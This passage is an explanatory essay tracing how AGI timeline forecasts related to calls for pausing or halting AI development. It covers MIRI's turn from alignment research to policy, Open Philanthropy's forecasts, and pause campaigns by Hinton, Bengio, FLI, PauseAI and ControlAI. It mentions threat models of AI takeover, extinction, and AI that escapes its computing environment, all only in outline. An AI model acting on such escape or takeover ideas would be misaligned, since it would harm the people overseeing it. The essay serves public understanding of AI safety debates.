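Yudkowsky objected on nearly opposite grounds, writing in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the catastrophe unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Grace replied that even a year or two is worth having, because research continues, relations between countries shift, and public opinion can change fast, as it did about Covid in February 2020. People might use that time to win a longer delay. She also doubted the delay would be so short, since regulation often holds things up for much longer than two years.

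Others worried that AI research would never restart if it were halted. Grace found this so wild that she suspected she was missing part of the reasoning.

A more sophisticated argument was that faster progress now might be safer. If developers held back while computer chips kept improving, the next developer to push ahead could make a sudden leap, which would be harder to manage than steady growth. People in the field call this stored-up potential an "overhang". Another argument was that if only a short pause was possible, it might do the most good just before AI became dangerous, because safety research may go better with more advanced systems to study. Grace thought these arguments could go either way and did not try to settle them.

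Ngo is much more critical of arguments about overhangs. Progress in AI tends to build on itself, so early work usually makes later work happen sooner. He noticed that people defended speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on and assumed that something else would hold back the rest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him that faster progress in algorithms would help with an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing this when he heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

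Some people wanted AI sooner because aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and greatly lengthen lives, and a delay of decades could mean that people now alive would miss these benefits. Nick Beckstead suggested in 2015 that early AI might also reduce other catastrophic risks by helping humanity deal with them sooner. Grace had not heard Beckstead's argument lately. She responded to the hope for longer lives by saying that narrower AI systems might do a lot for medicine without the danger, though she knew that others disagreed.

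The objection may be missing from her list partly because of whom she talked to. People who expected AGI in 2060 had little need for a reason not to halt it in 2022, and she gathered the list in the months before publication, when some forecasters already expected AGI sooner than they once had. But in earlier years, people with short timelines had not asked for a halt either. Ngo remembers Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at DeepMind, arguing in 2019 that AGI was about six years away. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021.

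### Did long timelines misdirect the money?

Timelines could still have shaped the strategy through funding. Yudkowsky has argued for years that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, expected AI later than it should have. In December 2021 he attacked Cotra's "biological anchors" model, the basis of her 2020 median of about 2050. He thought the human brain was almost no guide to how much computation AI would need, because machines would use computing power so differently. He later summarized his message to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on a direction for the error, her timelines were too long.

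Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, replied the same month that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions the report did not make. Karnofsky valued the report as a rough bound on how late advanced AI was likely to arrive, not as a way to predict the exact year.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2025, writing that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, especially those in Oxford, had held bad timelines and bad estimates of the risk. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, supplied much of the field's money and staff. Along with Cotra's model, he criticized a report by Joe Carlsmith that estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Yudkowsky considers this method a fallacy that makes almost anything look unlikely. He recalled the foundation's staff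 telling him that the two reports represented the views it would use to judge MIRI's funding requests.

He asked whether anyone with both shorter timelines and a higher estimate of the risk had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. He was not impressed that the foundation had let people argue for such views.

The defenders' first answer was that 2050 was a median with wide error bars, and people who relied on it had publicly allowed a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Yudkowsky rejected this excuse. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. The comparison is a little unfair, because a funder can act on a 10% chance. One defender said that Open Philanthropy had done so, and that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at short timelines or high risk. But the defender gave this as an impression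 and did not list grants to support it.

The Oxford researchers had better evidence. In 2017, one of them had eight staff at the university's Future of Humanity Institute draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079. The middle of the group was 2034, which was 17 years away and far sooner than the 30 years or more that Yudkowsky attributed to them.

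Defenders also pointed out that Cotra had done better than many other forecasters. In her 2020 report, she expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has long argued for short timelines, had put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that the model was useless, since people could get either Cotra's date or Kokotajlo's by choosing their inputs. Kokotajlo replied that his intuitions had shaped his inputs, but that working through the model had also changed his intuitions.

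Forecasters can also predict AI too early. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which one critic read as a median forecast of late 2028. The critic expected the prominent forecasts of AGI by 2027 to be much too early, and thought Cotra would then deserve some credit for resisting them. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a detailed wrong answer. He has a point about false precision, but a foundation still has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save.

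Another participant remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, the published forecasts made the field look less worried than it was.

Even if Yudkowsky is right that belief in long timelines influenced where funding went, a belief in shorter ones would not necessarily have led to a campaign for a halt. It might have sent more money to MIRI or to more urgent research. Since at least 2017, Yudkowsky himself had expected disaster by 2030, yet as late as 2022 he was still arguing that restraint by the leading developers would gain very little time.

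## Why did MIRI turn from alignment research to arguing for a halt?

By March 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt, and by the end of that year MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost faith in their main research programme in 2020, when they already thought AGI might come soon, but they responded by looking for better research. In 2023 they came to believe that governments and the public might listen. That belief explains the timing of the turn better than any change in MIRI's timelines, although short timelines were part of why its leaders had given up on the research.

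### The research that "largely failed"

MIRI had changed course several times before. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012, the staff mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about extinction risks and clear reasoning. From 2013, they focused on "agent foundations", the theory of how a reasoning system forms beliefs, makes decisions and pursues goals.

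In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved more engineering. Modern AI developers rely on gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a system in small steps to improve its outputs. It works very well, but developers can't read the reasoning of the systems it produces. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, hoped to find other foundations for AI that would be practical to build on and possible to align. MIRI kept most of this work secret by default, for fear of helping people build dangerous AI sooner.

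MIRI's alignment research was meant to serve a narrower version of Yudkowsky's early plan to build a safe AI first. A careful developer would build an AGI that it understood thoroughly, with only the abilities needed for a few scientific and engineering tasks that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. MIRI aimed to help steer developers towards designs that could be aligned.

At the end of 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later its leaders gave up on the research programme. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky had too little hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind the programme.

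MIRI changed course partly because Soares thought its research was moving too slowly, given how much time seemed to be left before AGI and how hard alignment looked. He wrote that the field was working under a deadline, so it was better to abandon a slow project for one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. Beliefs about timelines therefore helped end MIRI's main research programme two years before ChatGPT was released.

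The leaders still planned to do research and did not conclude that anyone should stop building AI. They listed three possible research plans: MIRI could house a wider range of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the failed programme into later work. MIRI told supporters in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was looking for new approaches to the alignment problem. Its leaders did not expect others to succeed where they had failed, since they remained pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from the rest of the field.

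### Two years of looking for a plan

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better approach. It still supported agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 programme, but on a smaller scale, and its leaders argued at length with other researchers about the risk from AI. Soares and Yudkowsky stopped focusing mainly on alignment research.

A colleague of Soares and Yudkowsky explained their thinking on a forum in 2022, though he noted that they hadn't checked his account. He wrote that the old projects had produced results, but too slowly for the two to believe that humanity's survival would depend on them, given how soon they expected AGI. They still wanted other people to try. The colleague hoped to see hundreds of researchers attempt hundreds of approaches, and said MIRI would help fund anyone whose ideas had "a shred of hope in them", but few such people turned up.

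MIRI had enough money to continue its alignment research. A couple of large cryptocurrency donations had increased its reserves in 2021, and in 2024 a forum user named Roko counted 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. MIRI's annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, mainly because it had less research it wanted to fund.

MIRI's leaders also began to speak more openly. In a discussion MIRI published in November 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022, he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He began the post by saying that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment and that survival was unattainable (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

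Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" strategy was less of a surrender than it sounds. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to about 2% therefore adds as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second change makes survival more likely by a much larger amount. So people could take pride in useful work even if they expected to lose.

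He also warned readers against desperate measures. He argued that someone who says "we're all dead anyway unless this works" has stopped planning for the real world and will probably make other comfortable assumptions. He told people not to lie about how much hope there was, and not to drop their ethics for schemes that wouldn't save anyone. He said he had tried for a while not to frighten people, but that hadn't worked either, and there were now no plans left for their panic to disrupt.

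Many readers couldn't tell how much of this was an April Fool's joke. A colleague replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. Dying with dignity wasn't really a strategy, and not everyone at MIRI was as gloomy as Yudkowsky. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the chance of AI going badly wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Other readers disliked the framing more than the forecast. One replied in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that they found it demotivating and doubted it would help people improve the odds.

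Pessimism at MIRI also predated the recent advances in AI. The same colleague cited a newspaper's report that in 2014 Soares gave humanity a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative mood impressed him, and then fell again. He kept doing research throughout, so a low chance of success did not by itself lead him into politics.

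By the end of 2022, MIRI's staff were publicly saying that people should stop building towards AGI. One of them later recalled that they said this mostly on general principle, because they had no better idea than to share what they had long believed. He added that Grace's essay on slowing down AI probably hadn't changed MIRI's mind, except as one more sign that people were receptive. MIRI became optimistic about policy in 2023.

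### A better reception than they expected

Yudkowsky gave a long interview to the podcast *Bankless* in February 2023 and published his call for a halt in TIME magazine in March. The article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week, and reporters raised it at a White House press briefing. That May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on the subject. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the forum by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

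Gretta Duleba, who joined MIRI in 2023 to run its communications, wrote that staff were used to people in technology dismissing their arguments and had wrongly expected everyone else to do the same. Ordinary people could now use GPT-4 themselves, so AGI no longer sounded to them like distant science fiction.

She also said that, according to her colleagues, MIRI had long kept quiet about how powerful AI could become because it worried that talking about it would only make people want to build it faster. Many of them now thought that AI had already attracted so much money and attention that keeping quiet no longer helped. This made speaking out less risky regardless of when AGI would arrive.

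In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy over the previous year. It would now seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a broad audience, and continue some research. It would probably give policy and communications priority over research.

Bourgon, who wrote the announcement, gave two reasons for the turn. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and the moderate success of its communications had made it more hopeful about that work. He wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed worse.

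His list of the year's developments began with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had impressed some staff more than they expected. MIRI "already had short timelines", he wrote, but these models made it seem more plausible to some staff that someone could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. He put the change in public opinion second and the change among scientists and other prominent people third.

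### What the staff expected

In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most of them expected it in under ten years, but one said 52, and this single answer pulled up the mean a good deal. (If ten people replied, the mean without it would be about 10.4.)

A median of nine years points to about 2032, close to the Metaculus forecast for general AI that March and well before the date AI researchers gave that year. MIRI differed from the Metaculus crowd in its view of what would happen when AGI arrived.

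MIRI published no comparable poll from an earlier year, so the result can't show how far its staff's timelines had moved. Bourgon used "soon" to mean that AGI could well be a few years away and "no longer" seemed likely to be thirty or more, which hints that people at MIRI had once thought thirty years likely. But Yudkowsky had already bet in 2017 that the world would end by 2030, so for him at least the change was not recent.

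One staff member dissented in the notes to the announcement. This person agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought it was best at research and should keep doing a lot of it, such as developing safety standards and working out how regulators should measure whether a system met them. The dissenter expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from new regulation in the next one to three years. The dissent was about what MIRI was good at and whom it could influence, and did not mention AGI being further away.

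### From laboratory to campaign

Duleba set out the communications strategy in May 2024. MIRI now aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and in the meantime asked them for an off switch. Its main audience was politicians and their staff, followed by the advisers they trusted, especially those in national security, and the general public. It still wanted to debate technical experts, because only they could properly test its claims.

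Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She replied that plenty of organisations were already communicating cautiously, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also argued that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a softened message would never lead to the drastic measures MIRI wanted. Her team would not organise protests or build frightening demonstrations of AI. It wanted a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already stretched.

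Harlan Stewart announced in April 2024 that MIRI was also starting a group to work on the technical side of regulation, which became the Technical Governance Team. It began with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and hoped to have between five and eight by the end of the year. They planned to look for weaknesses in AI companies' voluntary safety policies, answer official consultations and design rules that would still work as AI became more capable. The team later contributed to the European Union's code of practice for AI and drafted the treaty for a halt.

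MIRI's alignment research shrank but did not disappear. A reader of its June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked how Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others known for the agent foundations work were "going to eat". The reader also asked why an organisation that wanted a pause wouldn't pay for the research the pause was supposed to make time for, and whether the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute still suited it. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research. Late in 2024 a staff member called the amount "much less than before", and a year later MIRI called it small.

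The campaign started slowly. In its December 2024 update, MIRI projected spending of $5.6 million for the year, close to its 2022 low. A reader complained that the update gave hardly any details of what MIRI had done. A staff member agreed, said that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait.

In 2025 most of MIRI's preparation went into one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, which became a New York Times bestseller. By December MIRI had about seven people in communications and expected to have spent $7.1 million that year. It had spent a similar amount, $7.7 million, on quite different work in 2020, when its research team was at its largest.

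MIRI's leaders did not know whether the people who had funded alignment research would also fund a campaign for a halt. Open Philanthropy alone had given $4.38 million in 2020. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports mixed results at first. The fundraiser aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million from a matching fund. Of about 350 donors, 195 were new, but the 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder, gave $10 million. Together, the donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

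Before those two gifts arrived, MIRI's 2026 budget was around $8 million, though it could exceed $10 million. MIRI (2025) planned to write less new material that year and to help others use what it already had. It has since started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and has compiled a memo of Chinese statements supporting international cooperation.

### Timelines, failure or opportunity?

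MIRI's history gives a rough test of the possible causes, because they did not all appear at once.

| Period | Did its leaders think AGI might be near? | Had its main research failed? | Did its leaders think the public would listen? | What MIRI mainly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Yes | Not yet | No | Research, mostly in secret |
| 2021–2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Looked for new plans and spoke more openly |
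| From 2023 | Yes, and sooner for some staff | Yes | More than before | Policy and communications |

Short timelines alone don't explain why MIRI turned to politics. Yudkowsky made his bet in 2017, but MIRI started an ambitious research programme instead of turning to politics then. People who expect AGI soon and still believe in their research have good reason to work faster. Soares reasoned much like this in 2020, when he cited the approaching deadline as a reason to switch to more promising research.

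MIRI did not turn to politics immediately after its research failed either. For at least two years, its leaders had both short timelines and a failed programme, and they responded by looking for new ideas, offering to fund other people's and telling their readers how bad things were. If they had thought AGI was a century away, the failure would have mattered much less. The natural response would have been to try again, since Soares still had some hope in the theory behind the programme and a few staff were trying to rescue it.

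A receptive public would have had little effect on MIRI if its research had been going well. MIRI thinks it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. If its leaders had expected to solve alignment in time, they would probably have used their new fame to promote their methods. They might have ended up near the dissenting staff member's position, with some policy work and a lot of research.

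The turn probably needed all of these conditions, and the public's response changed last. That explains why MIRI adopted the strategy in 2023 although its research had failed in 2020. The table can't confirm this, because MIRI never had a receptive public while its research was succeeding or while AGI seemed distant.

The dates also make it hard to separate two possible causes, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shortened some of the staff's timelines and made the public readier to listen in the same few months. One could argue that the shorter timelines changed MIRI's course and the friendly reception only encouraged it. Bourgon's account counts slightly against this, since he described the models as "a further pessimistic update" for people who already expected AGI soon, and the public's response as the source of new hope. He was explaining the decision to supporters after the fact, and such accounts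 tend to be tidier than the decisions themselves. But the plans of December 2020 were written down at the time, and they did not include a halt.

Despair over alignment better explains why Yudkowsky first spoke out than the reception of his interview and article, which came too late to be the cause. He had decided by April 2022 that there was nothing left to lose by speaking plainly. When he did so in front of a large audience, people took him more seriously than he expected, and MIRI built its strategy on that response.

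Timelines still mattered a great deal, in two less direct ways. First, they determined how fast the research had to be. A programme that needs thirty years will finish in time only if AGI is more than thirty years away, so when Soares called the work too slow he was also making a judgement about timelines. Agent foundations, for example, was not the programme that he said had failed, and one employee later called it "a slam dunk at the time". It still lost its central place, and by 2022 the leaders thought that none of MIRI's existing projects was moving fast enough.

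Other people's timelines also mattered, perhaps more than MIRI's own. If Duleba was right, the public became willing to listen because GPT-4 made AGI seem real and close. Shorter timelines among politicians and journalists would then have given MIRI an audience, even if its own staff had barely changed their forecasts. In 2025 MIRI told visitors to its website that recent advances had "dramatically shortened estimates" of when superintelligence would arrive. Yet Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time in their book forecasting how quickly AGI will appear, and insist only that somebody will predictably build superintelligence at some point.

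By January 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky thought not only that research was too slow, but that humans shouldn't attempt to align superintelligence at all with their present abilities. They thought people should first make themselves more intelligent, for instance by running human minds on computers, and leave the problem to their smarter successors. Others at MIRI had varying levels of hope in this plan. For anyone who shares Soares and Yudkowsky's view, a few extra years would not be a good reason to return to the old research.

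### Did MIRI give up the wrong thing?

Some readers welcomed the announcement, and one called it humble. Another thought it would probably do more harm than good. This critic saw few people with any political power among the commenters applauding it, but some who might have helped to solve alignment. The critic argued that MIRI would probably not win much influence but would put people off technical work.

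MIRI had largely accepted the first half of this in advance, since Bourgon had called the policy work very unlikely to succeed. He argued that the alternatives were worse. Even if politicians ignored MIRI for now, it could prepare proposals for them to pick up after a serious but survivable AI disaster. MIRI was also poorly suited to policy work in some respects. American law limits how much it can spend on lobbying because it is a charity, and it had hired most of its staff for their technical ability. Duleba, who had helped edit the TIME article, also conceded that its wording about airstrikes was a mistake.

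Another commenter criticised MIRI's public case, arguing that it was premature to shut down a whole field on the basis of informal arguments and analogies. This commenter put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century below 20%, compared with the 80% or more attributed to several people at MIRI. MIRI's researchers rarely predicted anything that would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could check whether they were right. Yudkowsky's usual reply is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them, as when a chess program is sure to beat a human but nobody can foresee its moves. The point is fair for chess, because thousands of past games support it. An organisation that publishes less technical research also has fewer chances to earn sceptics' trust.

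MIRI answered the criticism that it discouraged researchers by saying it was still funding some alignment work. In 2022 its staff had also been urging more people to try the problem. The critic could reply that the message "humans shouldn't be attempting this" is unlikely to attract researchers. One reader said "death with dignity" had finally convinced them to work on alignment, while another expected it to demoralise many others. Nobody seems to have counted how many people MIRI's pessimism drew into the field or drove out of it.

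There is slightly more evidence about influence, though most of it comes from MIRI. In December 2025, MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It said it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

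## Who else called for a pause or halt in 2023 and 2024, and did they cite shorter timelines?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, both said in 2023 that they expected human-level AI in roughly 5 to 20 years, far sooner than they had once thought. Bengio signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, but Hinton did not. Most of the organisations that called for a pause or halt in 2023 and 2024 did not say when they expected human-level AI. They wrote about how fast companies were racing and how little anyone could control the systems those companies built.

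### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. The forum post *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* gathers what he told journalists in the spring of 2023. In March he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less and wouldn't completely rule out five. On 1 May, when the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google, he said he had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away "or even longer". Two days later he predicted it would arrive in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

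It is hard to say how many years he cut from his estimate, because his two earlier figures don't quite match and both are memories, not forecasts he wrote down at the time. His newer range has barely moved since May 2023, when he forecast 2028 to 2043. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* presents his April 2025 forecast of 4 to 19 years as a significant acceleration, but that range runs from 2029 to 2044.

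Hinton no longer thought the brain was a better learner than AI models. He estimated that GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's hundred trillion, yet it seemed to have perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Identical copies of a model can also train on different data and share everything they learn, which people can't do. He was also impressed by how GPT-4 solved a small puzzle. He told it that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. Its answer was to paint the blue rooms yellow.

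Hinton still didn't ask for a pause. He told CNN that he hadn't signed the letter because China would carry on if America stopped, and because it would be very hard to verify who was still working. He told *MIT Technology Review* that stopping "might be quite sensible" but that it was "completely naive" to think anyone would. He wanted a big effort to find solutions and admitted that he had none. Yet he also told CNN that China and the United States might be able to agree on preventing an AI takeover, because both would lose from it, as they would from a nuclear war. That is close to what supporters of an international halt were hoping for. He didn't explain why countries could cooperate on preventing a takeover but not on a pause.

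Bengio describes a similar change in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", but in 2023 he put it 5 to 20 years away with 90% confidence. That range ends in 2043, before the headline date of 2047 in that autumn's AI Impacts survey. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him as saying that he and Hinton reached much the same conclusion without talking to each other.

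Bengio's account is good evidence that a shorter timeline can change what someone does, because he already knew the argument that AI could be dangerous. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of AI, and understood its reasoning, but he thought the problem would matter only in the distant future. He also assumed that AI by then would work quite differently from current systems, which would make it hard to design safety measures in advance.

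When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought might need new ingredients. OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data.

He signed the letter that spring, mostly out of fear of misuse. Language models had learned a lot about people and society, and someone could cheaply adapt one for malicious use or turn it into an agent that acted on the internet. He thought more powerful systems could lead to catastrophe within a few years through carelessness, malice or loss of control. That is a short timeline for dangerous AI, though it doesn't depend on AGI arriving that soon.

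In July, Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years. "The shorter timeline is more worrisome," he said, according to IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. He had asked for a short pause in March, but by July he was asking mainly for government action, and his published testimony recommends caution, regulation and more money for research. He did not ask for an indefinite halt either time.

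### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting experts including Bengio and Russell. It contains no forecast of AGI. Its case was that AI was already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and that companies were already racing to build systems that nobody could reliably control. The nearest thing to a claim about timing is the reply "That point is now" to OpenAI, which had written that at some point developers might need independent reviews before training new systems and might have to agree to limit the growth of computing power.

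The Future of Life Institute came a little closer to giving a timeline nine days after the date on the letter. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote that they assumed AGI was "possible and sooner than many expected", but that they might be wrong. They told readers who considered AGI hype that this was fine, because people could already do harm with existing systems. One of their examples was a drug-design model that researchers had shown in 2022 could also design new biochemical weapons.

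More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but that total is weak evidence of how many had shortened their timelines. Someone who expected AGI in 2080 could have signed it out of concern about propaganda or jobs, and the institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with everything in it.

The institute wrote that the new regulators and other measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and it hoped that a six-month pause would build the political will for them. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Neither the letter nor the FAQ estimates how long alignment would take. Six months therefore looks like a length that companies might accept, rather than an estimate of the time between the arrival of advanced AI and a solution to alignment.

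The one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 contains no call to stop and gives no date, though people sometimes group it with the pause letter. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it, and several signatories kept training more powerful systems, which didn't contradict the statement.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer who ran a software company, founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the group's name to the Future of Life Institute's letter. Meindertsma had spent several years reading about AI safety, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, but his career was not in alignment research.

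According to *Safety First*, a magazine profile of him, ChatGPT's sudden success and warnings from people such as Hinton turned this interest into alarm. He stopped going to work. He said he cried every other day and felt that each goodbye to his parents or friends could be the last. Hinton had helped to inspire a campaign to stop AI development, although he thought it naive to expect development to stop.

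Meindertsma said that most early members had a background in AI safety or worked in technology. They held their first protest on 23 May outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels. PauseAI (2023) wanted governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on the risks and to pause development "until we are sufficiently prepared", but it didn't define "sufficiently".

The group's later proposal is far more specific. PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign, and for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. PauseAI counts a system as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

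- it has more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations;
- its developers can expect it to outperform GPT-4.

PauseAI's proposed pause would end when people knew how to build such systems safely and could keep them under democratic control. The group accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train these systems. Despite the group's name, its proposal is a halt that could become permanent.

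PauseAI says in its FAQ that superintelligence could be months or decades away, and that nobody knows for sure. The group thinks people should act as if they had very little time left, so that AI doesn't catch them off guard. In support, it claims that three years earlier "we" had expected AI to pass the SAT in 2055, and that AI passed it in April 2023. This is probably a loose version of the old Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI, in which the SAT was only one of four tests.

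The precautionary argument requires only a fair chance that superintelligence will arrive early, which anyone very unsure about the date should accept. It doesn't depend on that example or on a short median forecast. It wouldn't persuade someone confident that superintelligence was decades away.

PauseAI doesn't think current models threaten human survival, and it expects most of the next ones won't either. It wants to stop early because it thinks developers will eventually build one that does. It also worries that training will become cheaper. If someone could train a superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, inspectors could no longer enforce a halt by tracking large collections of chips. PauseAI therefore suggests considering limits on better hardware and on the publication of more efficient training methods.

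### A call based on dates

*Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, a forum post from autumn 2023, explicitly cites short timelines as a reason to stop. It estimates that AGI is zero to five years away and that p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, is about 90% if AGI arrives. It concludes from these two estimates that a global stop is the only reasonable hope.

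The post bases its date on growth in computing power. It puts GPT-4's training at 10²⁵ operations in 2022 and assumes that effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, grows 10.5-fold each year. That gives about 10²⁸ in 2025 and 10³¹ in 2028, and the post suggests that AGI probably needs an amount between the two. At this rate, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only three years. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, the same error would move it by five. The requirement is the weakest step, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, or whether computing power is enough.

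The proposed stop would last until nearly all experts agreed that AI was safe, or until a worldwide democratic mandate allowed development to resume. The post estimates that safety researchers would have enough useful work for at least five years. Although its title mentions timelines, some of its arguments don't depend on them. It argues that even a 10% chance of doom amounts to roughly a billion expected deaths, that no company should take such a gamble for everyone without their consent, and that perhaps people shouldn't build AGI at all.

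The post opens by claiming that people who argue against stopping have either long timelines or a low p(doom). The first commenter to reply, evhub, was a counterexample. He put p(doom) at around 80% and considered short timelines a serious possibility, but thought global stops and pauses were "basically unworkable". He preferred that governments enforce Responsible Scaling Policies, under which a developer may train a more powerful model only after meeting set safety standards.

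Evhub was quite confident that developers could scale up AI at least another hundredfold or so before it could end the world, and his worry began with the generation of models after next. The author replied that that generation was only a couple of years away. Their views on timing were close, and evhub agreed that the rules had to become law within a few years if timelines were very short. They disagreed about what governments would accept and who should decide when to resume. Evhub didn't trust the world's median voter to judge whether an AI system was safe, and the author didn't trust policies that came from AI companies.

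### Twenty years without superintelligence

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for governments. In the first phase, countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, including bans on AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its computing environment. In the second, an international system would keep these limits in place despite rivalry between countries. In the third, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

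ControlAI's summary gives no date for superintelligence. The 20 years are how long the first phase should hold, not a forecast or an expiry date. But there would be little point in preventing superintelligence for 20 years if it would take 30 years to build anyway, so ControlAI must think there is a serious chance that it would otherwise come sooner.

Other proposals from these years would set different kinds of limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It favours holding back "godlike" systems until experts and policymakers are confident that developers can build them safely. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates*, wants humanity to choose not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI, not only to delay it.

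*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (November 2024) offers an alternative for people who find PauseAI's global stop politically unpalatable. It argues that alignment has progressed much more slowly than AI itself, which someone can believe without expecting advanced AI by any particular year.

### How the calls compare

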